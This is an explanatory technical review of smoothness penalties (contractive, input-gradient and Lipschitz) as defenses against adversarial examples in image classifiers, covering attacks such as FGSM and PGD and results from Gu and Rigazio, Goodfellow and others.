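# Contractive, Jacobian and Lipschitz penalties as defenses against adversarial examples

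## How small input changes can change a network's answer

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "7". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of learned numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small change, called a perturbation, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. People usually cannot see the change and would give the altered picture its original label.

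Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found a small perturbation that changed the network's answer for every image they tried, on every network they tried. In one test, they trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Perturbations chosen to cause errors, averaging 0.058, made the network misread every training image, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors.

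Several of the earliest defenses train the network so that its output changes slowly as its input changes. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes, and the penalty grows with some measure of the network's sensitivity. Contractive penalties measure how sensitive each layer is to the layer below it. Jacobian penalties measure how sensitive the class scores are to the pixels, and Lipschitz penalties limit the maximum sensitivity possible at any input.

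### Norms, scores and gradients

A change counts as small if it is within the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The meaning of ε depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of 2.8, while changing only one pixel by 0.1 gives 0.1 for both. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the l-infinity norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice because people notice how many pixels change as well as how much.

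*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the budgets that have since become conventional: 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10 (a set of small color photographs in ten classes), and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet (a much larger set with a thousand classes). A budget of 8/255 lets every color value change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit (z₁, z₂ and so on), and outputs the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so the classifier errs when the margin is negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on an example. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability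 the network gives to the correct class.

The input gradient, ∇ℓ(x), is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. An attacker can use it to choose which way to change each pixel, and can compute it with one backward pass through the network. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For ten digit classes and 784 pixels, it has 10 rows and 784 columns. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's Euclidean length. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is easier to compute than the spectral norm and never smaller.

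While gradients and Jacobians describe a network at one input, the Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. It is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. When both changes are measured by Euclidean length, L equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs.

### Many small pushes in the same direction

A single weighted sum shows why chosen perturbations can change a network's output much more than random ones. Suppose a score s = w·x has 784 inputs, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker can change each input by 0.1. If she adds 0.1 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.1 wherever it is negative, each change raises the score by 0.005, for a total of 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If she picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √784 × 0.005 = 0.14.

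The two perturbations have the same size in either norm, but the aligned one has 28 times the effect of the random one. Suppose there are only two classes, and let s be the logit of the wrong class minus that of the correct one, which is the margin with its sign reversed. If s starts at −2, the wrong class has a probability of about 12%. The aligned perturbation raises s to 1.92 and that probability to about 87%, while the random one barely changes either. The ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 388 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels.

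Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this arithmetic into an attack. A deep network has no single weight vector, so they put the input gradient in its place. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full budget along the sign of the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

One step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with ε at 0.007, changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, FGSM caused a linear softmax classifier to misclassify 99.9% of test images and a deeper "maxout" network to misclassify 89.4%.

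FGSM uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, computes a new gradient at each, and moves the image back within the allowed perturbation whenever a step exceeds it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points around each image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better.

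PGD still fails on some networks, for instance when the step size is badly chosen. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. It combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the inputs are unmodified. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and in nearly every case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, it was lower by more than 10%. Any robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it.

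Even good models lose accuracy under attack, and how much they lose depends on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swin-L, a large ImageNet classifier, has an accuracy of 79.7% on clean images. With perturbations of up to 4/255, its accuracy is 63.9% under a 100-step PGD attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack. For ResNet-101, a smaller classifier, the figures are 71.0%, 46.5% and 42.2%.

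Those classifiers got their robustness from adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as two nested problems, where the inner one finds the perturbation that raises the loss most and the outer one adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation. Adversarial training is the standard that any smoothness penalty has to compete with. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison was adversarially trained, and its accuracy is 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

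### Pockets or straight lines

Szegedy and colleagues speculated that deep networks, because they are highly nonlinear, have low-probability "pockets" of wrong answers scattered through the space of images. In this account, each pocket is so small that random sampling almost never hits one, but there are so many that one lies close to nearly every image, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin later pointed out that the analogy doesn't explain why training should produce such a strange classification rule.

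Szegedy and colleagues also gave a more concrete explanation based on instability. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by some maximum factor, and the product of these factors limits how far the whole network can stretch it. They noted that a small enough product rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. They proposed penalizing each layer's maximum factor, and the Lipschitz defenses grew out of this proposal. They also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, which brought the test error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary penalty on large weights.

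Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the reverse, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly in a space with many dimensions, as in the weighted sum above. This view is now known as the linearity hypothesis. Engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because such components are easy to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits followed nearly straight lines and the wrong answers filled one long unbroken stretch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of tiny pockets. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, similarly concluded that the blind spots are relatively large and continuous, because adding random noise to adversarial images to move them out of the blind spots gave poor results.

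The linear view suggested two other defenses. The first, adversarial training with FGSM, cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on inputs with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, as expected if random perturbations mostly cancel out. The second was to use more nonlinear models, such as radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond strongly only near stored points. A shallow RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, but its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%. Deeper RBF networks that resisted the attack did not train well.

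Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a penalty on the size of the weights, and its poor results were an early sign that penalties of this kind can fail. In a two-class linear model, the worst l-infinity perturbation lowers the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training looks much like a penalty on that sum. However, the penalty keeps shrinking the weights even after the margin is comfortably large, when adversarial training would stop. In a deep network, the penalty also overestimates the harm an attacker can do, because no single perturbation lines up with all the weight vectors at once. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was so strong that the network stayed at over 5% error on its own training set. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but brought no benefit.

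The linearity hypothesis has drawn serious objections. Tanay and Griffin noted that the ordinary score w·x also grows with the number of inputs if weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so more dimensions need not make a classifier relatively easier to fool. When they enlarged MNIST digits to 200 by 200 pixels, the change needed per pixel stayed about the same. They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples, in which the left half of every image is noise and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, and an attacker can change its answer only by visibly changing the right half. This seems to refute the claim that linearity and high dimension are enough to produce adversarial examples, but it doesn't dispute that perturbations aligned with the weights change the score more than random ones. Tanay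 and Griffin propose instead that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data, along directions in which the data hardly vary. They found that stronger regularization of a linear classifier reduces this tilt.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the paper counts the linear pieces on the line from an image to its FGSM version. Under the strict linear account there would be only one, but the line crossed many, and more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. In networks with robust training, the line crossed up to five times fewer pieces. The networks that resisted attack were therefore the more linear ones, which is evidence against the view that linearity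 itself is the defect. A weighted sum is vulnerable because it is steep. If its weights were a hundred times smaller, it would be just as linear, but the same input change would move its output only a hundredth as far.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, find that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They suggest the cause may be superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that changing one concept disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in small controlled networks that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. They do not think it is necessary, and present it as a complement to the older explanations.

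### Splitting the change in loss

A defense does not have to wait for the right explanation. What it must do is keep the loss from rising much anywhere within the budget, and a short piece of algebra separates the two ways in which the loss can rise. For a perturbation δ, the gradient predicts a new loss of ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x), a straight-line extrapolation. The linearity gap, γ (gamma), is the largest error of this prediction within the budget:

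γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

Now add and subtract the predicted change:

ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·∇ℓ(x) + (ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x))

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and the part in parentheses is never larger than γ. Therefore

|ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

Qin, Martens and colleagues state this bound in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) and build a training method on it. The gradient term is largest when δ lines up with the gradient. Its maximum is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries under an l-infinity budget, and ε times the gradient's Euclidean length under an l2 budget. If we treat the weighted sum of 784 inputs as the loss, γ is zero and the gradient term, 0.1 × 39.2 = 3.92, is the whole effect.

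When cross-entropy is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class holds more than half of the probability. So if the bound, which is the clean loss plus both terms, stays under 0.69, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label. In practice this is not a proof, because γ is a maximum over a whole neighborhood and Qin and colleagues can only search for it with gradient steps, which may miss the worst point.

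A penalty on the gradient term alone takes comparatively little compute, because it needs derivatives only at the training images, but it does not limit γ. Consider a loss with one input, ℓ(t) = 100t², at t = 0. The gradient there is zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow, but a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 1. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

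Alternatively, a penalty can reduce γ, making the loss closer to linear around each image. The gradient then becomes informative again for both defender and attacker, but the loss may still be steep. The bound is small only when both γ and the gradient term are small.

A designer can also limit the total change in the loss without splitting it into parts. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the norm used to measure the perturbation, a perturbation of size at most ε cannot raise it by more than Lε, however much the loss curves. This constraint is demanding because L must hold for every possible input, including regions where no real image lies. Adversarial training also targets the total change, but it lowers the loss only at the worst point its attack found, and a stronger attack may find a worse one.

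## Penalizing the sensitivity of each layer: the deep contractive network

Gu and Rigazio proposed the deep contractive network in 2014, soon after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. It is an ordinary classifier trained with an extra penalty that grows with the size of each layer's derivatives at the training images. The idea came from the contractive autoencoder, which was not designed as a defense against attacks.

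### The contractive autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. The encoder turns the input x into a list of numbers h, called the hidden representation, and the decoder computes an approximation of x from h. This training needs no labels, and around 2011 researchers often trained an autoencoder first and then used the encoder's weights to initialize a classifier.

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, wanted h to stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly. They added the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the reconstruction error L:

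L(x, x̂) + λ · ‖∂h/∂x‖²_F

Here x̂ is the decoder's attempt at x, and the coefficient λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts.

On its own, the penalty would be smallest if h were the same for every input, but then the decoder would produce the same output for every image. Scaling h down in the encoder and back up in the decoder would also lower the penalty without improving the representation. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by making the decoder reuse the encoder's weights. As a compromise between the penalty and reconstruction, h still responds to differences between training images, because the decoder needs that information, but responds much less to other changes.

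The features helped with classification. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units that started from these features and was then trained with labels had a test error of 1.14% on MNIST. The error was 1.78% when the network started from an ordinary autoencoder, and 1.68% when that autoencoder used weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights. On a gray-scale version of CIFAR-10, the errors were 47.86%, 55.47% and 55.03%, in the same order.

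Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) derived in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* that adding random noise to the training inputs has a similar effect to a Jacobian penalty. Suppose every pixel gets independent Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ. The part of the loss that changes linearly with the noise averages to zero, so the average rise in the loss comes from its curvature. For a squared error, this rise is about σ²‖J‖²_F plus a term that shrinks as the network's errors shrink, where J is the Jacobian of the network's output. The Frobenius norm therefore describes how much the output moves under a typical random perturbation, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one, whose effect depends on the spectral norm.

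### Why Gu and Rigazio penalized the classifier itself

Gu and Rigazio first tried to clean the images before classification by training an autoencoder to turn adversarial images back into the originals. On the attacks it was built for, the autoencoder reduced their smallest network's error from 99.9% to 2.3%.

However, an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through both parts. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the pairs directly, they found adversarial examples with an average distortion of 0.038 to 0.051, compared with 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone. A denoising autoencoder, which is trained to remove random noise and not on adversarial images, also made the pair easier to attack than the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio suspected that an autoencoder has extra blind spots because its training doesn't account for what the classifier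 needs. They concluded that the defense had to be part of the classifier's training, from the pixels to the final output.

The penalty they wanted was therefore on the whole network. If y is the network's output and t the correct label, the ideal objective is

L(t, y) + λ · ‖∂y/∂x‖

The deep contractive network penalizes each layer separately because penalizing the full Jacobian took too much computation. Computing the full Jacobian takes about one backward pass per class, while the gradient of the loss takes only one, and training must then differentiate the Jacobian's norm with respect to every weight. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same problem and also proposes a per-layer penalty to reduce computation, though penalties on the full Jacobian later became practical.

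Gu and Rigazio replaced the single norm with a sum over layers. Let h₀ be the input x, h₁ to h_H the outputs of the H hidden layers, and h_{H+1} the final output y. The objective becomes

L(t, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖, with j running from 1 to H + 1

Each term needs only the derivatives of one layer with respect to the layer below it. Rifai and colleagues had found that such a penalty takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error in the contractive autoencoder.

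In a classifier, the classification loss prevents collapse instead of the reconstruction error. It preserves less information, since a classifier needs only what separates the classes and can discard, say, the slant of a handwritten 7. The penalty can still be too strong. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that forcing the Jacobians to zero makes a piecewise linear network constant within each of its pieces, which severely damages its performance.

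### What the layer penalties measure

For a hidden layer, the penalty has a simple closed form. Unit i computes a weighted sum zᵢ of the layer's inputs, using a row of weights wᵢ, and then applies a nonlinear function φ. The derivative of its output with respect to input k is φ′(zᵢ) · wᵢₖ. Squaring these derivatives and adding them up gives

‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖²_F = Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² · ‖wᵢ‖²

This is the squared norm, as in the contractive autoencoder. Gu and Rigazio write their norms without the square, but both versions shrink when the same derivatives shrink.

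The most common choice of φ is the ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so the formula reduces to the sum of ‖wᵢ‖² over the active units, which is weight decay on the units that are active for the current image. If every unit were active on half of the training images, the average penalty would be half of ordinary weight decay on that layer. Because the slope is constant on each side of zero, the gradient of the penalty can only shrink weights and does not directly drive units to become inactive. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, training can also lower the penalty by moving units onto the flat parts.

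How well does the sum stand in for the ideal penalty? The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layer Jacobians, so small layer norms guarantee a small norm for the whole, as with the stretching factors of Szegedy and colleagues. The reverse does not hold, and two tiny linear layers are enough to show it:

- The first layer has the matrix diag(1, 0), which keeps the first of two numbers and replaces the second with zero.
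- The next layer has the matrix diag(0, 1), which keeps the second number and replaces the first with zero.

Together, the two layers output zero for every input, so their combined Jacobian is zero and no perturbation has any effect. Yet each layer has a squared Frobenius norm of 1, so the layer penalties add up to 2. If the second layer were also diag(1, 0), the sum would still be 2, but the pair would pass the first number through unchanged. The sum of the layer penalties can therefore be the same for a network that ignores its input and one that responds to it.

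Scarvelis and Solomon (2024) note in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* that, when a network has two parts, half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the parts' Jacobians is never below the nuclear norm of the whole network's Jacobian. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. Half the sum is 1 in both examples above, but the nuclear norm is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

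They also proved that the gap disappears at the optimum if the two parts can be any smooth functions and the layer between them can have any width. The loss plus the two-part penalty then has the same lowest value as the loss plus a penalty on the nuclear norm of the whole function's Jacobian. The wasted sensitivity in the first example would go away, because training could set both matrices to zero without changing the output. This result justifies the layer-wise shortcut better than Gu and Rigazio did. They wrote only that it does not guarantee an optimal solution to the ideal problem and that it limits the network's capacity. But the theorem doesn't cover their networks, which had more than two layers, each of limited width and each having to work for all images at once.

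Even in the ideal case, reducing the nuclear norm can make a network easier to attack. A Jacobian with singular values of 1.9 and 0 has a smaller nuclear norm than one with singular values of 1 and 1 (1.9 instead of 2), so it incurs a smaller penalty. But an attacker who is free to choose the direction of the perturbation can move the output by 1.9 times the perturbation's length with the first Jacobian, nearly twice as far as with the second.

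### Results on handwritten digits

Gu and Rigazio tested the penalty on MNIST with four networks. Two had two hidden ReLU layers, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The third put a classifier on top of an autoencoder layer of 400 units, and the fourth was a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They trained the penalized networks until their accuracy was close to that of the originals.

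Their attack was a variant of the one in Szegedy and colleagues' original paper. It uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization method, to find a perturbation r that minimizes

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, target label)

while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The constant c sets how much the size of the perturbation counts against the goal of reaching the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues searched for a suitable c for each image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio used one c for each network and dataset, which they chose to keep the perturbations small while more than 99% of the attacked images were misclassified.

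| Network | Test error, original | Test error, contractive | Average distortion, original | Average distortion, contractive | Increase in distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 | 27% |
| Two layers of 200 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 | 17% |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 | 8% |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 | 12% |

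All four contractive networks still misclassified 100% of the adversarial images. This alone doesn't mean the defense failed, because the attack accepts larger perturbations until it succeeds, and a large enough change can fool any classifier that uses more than one label. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge this and define progress as making the smallest successful perturbation more noticeable. By that measure, the penalty improved every network, but only by 8% to 27%.

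The distortion formula that Gu and Rigazio print is probably missing a square root. Szegedy and colleagues used the root-mean-square change per pixel, and their figures are close to Gu and Rigazio's. For similar autoencoder networks, they got 0.086 and Gu and Rigazio got 0.098. If the printed formula were correct, an average of 0.084 would correspond to a typical change of about 0.29 per pixel, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. That would be hard to reconcile with Gu and Rigazio's description of the perturbations as often imperceptible. The root affects the size of their claim, because without it the same figures would mean that the perturbations grew by only about 4% to 13%.

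Gu and Rigazio describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as insignificant. It was at most half a percentage point, but three of the four networks made between 25% and 33% more errors on these images. The networks that gained the most robustness also lost the most accuracy, and the one that lost none gained the least. These results are consistent with a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but four networks are too few to establish one.

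Training with Gaussian noise, a simpler method, came close to the same result. Gu and Rigazio tested it on the network with two layers of 200 units, using a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise on the input alone gave a distortion of 0.095 and a test error of 1.8%. Noise on the input and all hidden layers gave 0.099 and 2.0%, compared with 0.102 and 2.0% for the contractive penalty. So noise achieved four-fifths of the gain in distortion with the same test error, as one would expect from the link between noise and the Jacobian norm. Combining the penalty with input noise raised the distortion to 0.108 and the test error to 2.2%. Gu and Rigazio give one figure for each condition and don't report the variation between training runs, so the difference between 0.099 and 0.102 may not mean much.

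This can be consistent with the finding of Goodfellow and colleagues that training with noise barely helps, because they measured robustness differently, counting errors under FGSM with ε at 0.25. An average minimum distortion of about 0.1 is far below that, so a network could improve on Gu and Rigazio's measure and still fail nearly every time on the FGSM test.

Stronger weight decay would have been a natural comparison, since the contractive penalty is so similar to it for ReLU layers. The original networks already had weight decay with a coefficient of 0.001, except in the convolutional layers, but Gu and Rigazio report no runs with a larger coefficient. Szegedy and colleagues had varied the coefficient for a linear classifier on MNIST. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the average distortion by about 60%, from 0.062 to 0.1, and the test error from 7.4% to 9.4%. With a coefficient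 of 1, the distortion was 0.14 and the test error 20%. A linear classifier is a much weaker model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that smaller weights alone could explain some or all of the contractive network's gain.

The choice of attack is a bigger problem. Using one c for all images made many perturbations larger than necessary, and the excess may have differed between the original and the contractive networks. Like robust accuracy, an average distortion measured with one attack is only an upper limit on the true value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed how misleading such evidence can be when they tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded on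 100% of images. They also wrote that many early defenses had failed or brought only marginal improvements. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, says that deep contractive networks are reasonably robust to L-BFGS attacks and that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

Goodfellow and colleagues counted Gu and Rigazio's work among the first steps toward models that resist adversarial perturbations, but observed that no model had yet done so while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. Gu and Rigazio called their results initial and suggested measuring how much the layer-wise penalty loses compared with a penalty on the whole Jacobian.

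### The same penalty in 2026

The layer-wise penalty has since returned as a general method for improving accuracy. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, adds the following term to the training loss of a network with L layers:

λ · (1/L) Σₗ Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² · ‖wᵢ‖²

This is the closed form above, averaged over the layers. Martnishn cites the contractive autoencoder as a forerunner, but not the deep contractive network.

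Martnishn compared DREG with four other methods and with no regularization at all, in 960 training runs. The runs covered eight datasets of images, text, tables and heartbeat recordings, four activation functions (the φ above) and five random seeds. All networks were small, with two or three hidden layers, and λ was about 0.003 throughout. DREG had the highest average test accuracy, at 76.70%, but the differences were slight:

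| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| DREG | 76.70% |
| Dropout (switches off random units during training) | 76.55% |
| Spectral normalization (limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix) | 76.43% |
| Weight decay | 76.37% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 76.36% |
| None | 76.27% |

DREG's lead over no regularization, weight decay and the input-gradient penalty was statistically significant, but its lead over dropout (p = 0.19) and spectral normalization (p = 0.18) was not. Dropout ranks between DREG and spectral normalization in the overall averages, which doesn't support Martnishn's argument that these two layer-wise methods stand apart from the rest. DREG's largest advantage, 1.29 percentage points over the average of the alternatives, came on only 3,500 MNIST digits with 40% of the labels corrupted.

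DREG's results depended on the activation function. It was the best method on four of the eight datasets with GELU and on five with Swish, which are both smooth relatives of the ReLU. With the ReLU, it was best on only two, the same number as weight decay. This fits the closed form, in which the penalty on a ReLU layer is nearly weight decay. But DREG was never the best with tanh, another smooth function, so smoothness alone does not explain the pattern.

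Martnishn's experiments used wrong labels and random disturbances of the heartbeat signals as noise, but no adversarial attacks. Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

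## Penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input

Penalizing the gradient of the loss takes much less computation than penalizing the full Jacobian, which Gu and Rigazio had found too computationally intensive. The gradient is also taken through the whole network, from the pixels to the loss, so the penalty doesn't count any sensitivity that later layers cancel out.

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published such a penalty in the early 1990s and called it double backpropagation. They expected a network to make fewer errors on new data if it reacted less to small changes in its input, and did not have attackers in mind.

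### Double backpropagation

Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes the objective for one training image as

ℓ(x) + λ · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

where the second term is the squared Euclidean length of the input gradient. Drucker and LeCun used a squared error for ℓ, while later work on classifiers mostly uses cross-entropy.

In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its derivative with respect to every weight. Double backpropagation continues the backward pass down to the pixels, which gives the input gradient g. Since g depends on the weights, a second backward pass can differentiate its squared length, going back through the steps of both the forward pass and the first backward pass. The result is

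∇_w ‖g‖² = 2 · ∇_w (g · v), with v held fixed at the current value of g

The product g · v is a single number, the slope of the loss along v times the length of v, so training never has to build the full matrix of second derivatives.

According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), earlier researchers had trouble differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights and fell back on approximations, such as Gu and Rigazio's layer penalties. Drucker and LeCun had derived the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer. Automatic differentiation software now computes this derivative for almost any network. A penalty on the full Jacobian still needs one such calculation per class, although Etmann found a shortcut that saves up to a third of the time when the activation function is piecewise linear, like the ReLU.

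### The link to training on one-step attacks

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, connected gradient penalties to attacks. They started from the problem that Mądry and colleagues later made standard, which is to minimize the worst loss within the budget. To make it tractable, they replaced the loss around each image with its straight-line prediction. The worst case then has a closed form:

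max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of [ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x)] = ℓ(x) + ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. For an l-infinity budget, the dual is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the worst perturbation is the FGSM step. The l2 norm is its own dual. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the attacker's best choice is to change only the pixel whose derivative is largest in absolute value, and the penalty is that absolute value.

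Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, applied this to the form of adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues had used, which gives equal weight to the clean image and its one-step adversarial version:

½ℓ(x) + ½ℓ(x+δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + (ε/2) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q

For small ε, training on one-step attacks and penalizing the gradient are nearly equivalent. This was tested on CIFAR-10 by training small convolutional networks with l1 and l2 gradient penalties, with the one-step adversarial training that corresponds to each penalty, and with PGD training. All five methods gave nearly the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability to PGD. The choice between the l1 and l2 penalties hardly mattered because the two gradient norms stayed almost proportional across the trained networks.

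However, the attacks in this experiment could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, less than a sixth of the usual 8/255. The linear approximation gets worse with larger budgets, even for a linear classifier, because cross-entropy itself is curved. For the earlier weighted sum of 784 inputs, with a margin of 2 and a budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 3.92 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.06, but the linear approximation gives a loss of only 0.59. With a budget of 0.01, the approximation accounts for 84% of the rise.

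Lyu and colleagues also derived a second-order correction for the l2 case. They left out the curvature of the network's output probabilities, so their correction, ½ε²‖∇ℓ‖², depends only on the gradient. In the example with a budget of 0.1, the same formula with the l1 norm would add 0.11, but the true second-order term is 0.81.

Double backpropagation also differs from this scheme in that it squares the gradient norm. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) showed that the square corresponds to a different attacker, who may use a perturbation of any size but maximizes the loss minus a term that grows with the square of that size. This attacker makes larger changes where the loss is steeper, so the squared penalty acts more strongly on the images with the largest gradients.

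Lyu and colleagues trained on one-step l2 adversarial examples instead of computing the penalty directly. Test error fell from 0.94% to 0.78% for a maxout network on MNIST and from 12.93% to 12.28% for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks' robustness only against Gaussian noise, which is weak evidence of how they would handle adversarially chosen perturbations.

### When the pressure on the weights fades

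Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the difference between a fixed weight penalty and adversarial training for logistic regression, with a classifier that separated the 3s from the 7s in MNIST. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin is m = y(w·x + b) and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Since the worst l-infinity perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the two objectives are

- adversarial training: log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − m))
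- weight penalty: log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, noticed that the original formula for adversarial training related the label to the penalty incorrectly, so it penalized large weights for one digit and rewarded them for the other. The formula above is the corrected version.

Adversarial training pushes ‖w‖₁ down with strength ε times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class after the attack. If ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92, this probability is 87% for an image with a margin of 2, but only 0.2% for an image with a margin of 10. The weight penalty pushes with strength λ for both images.

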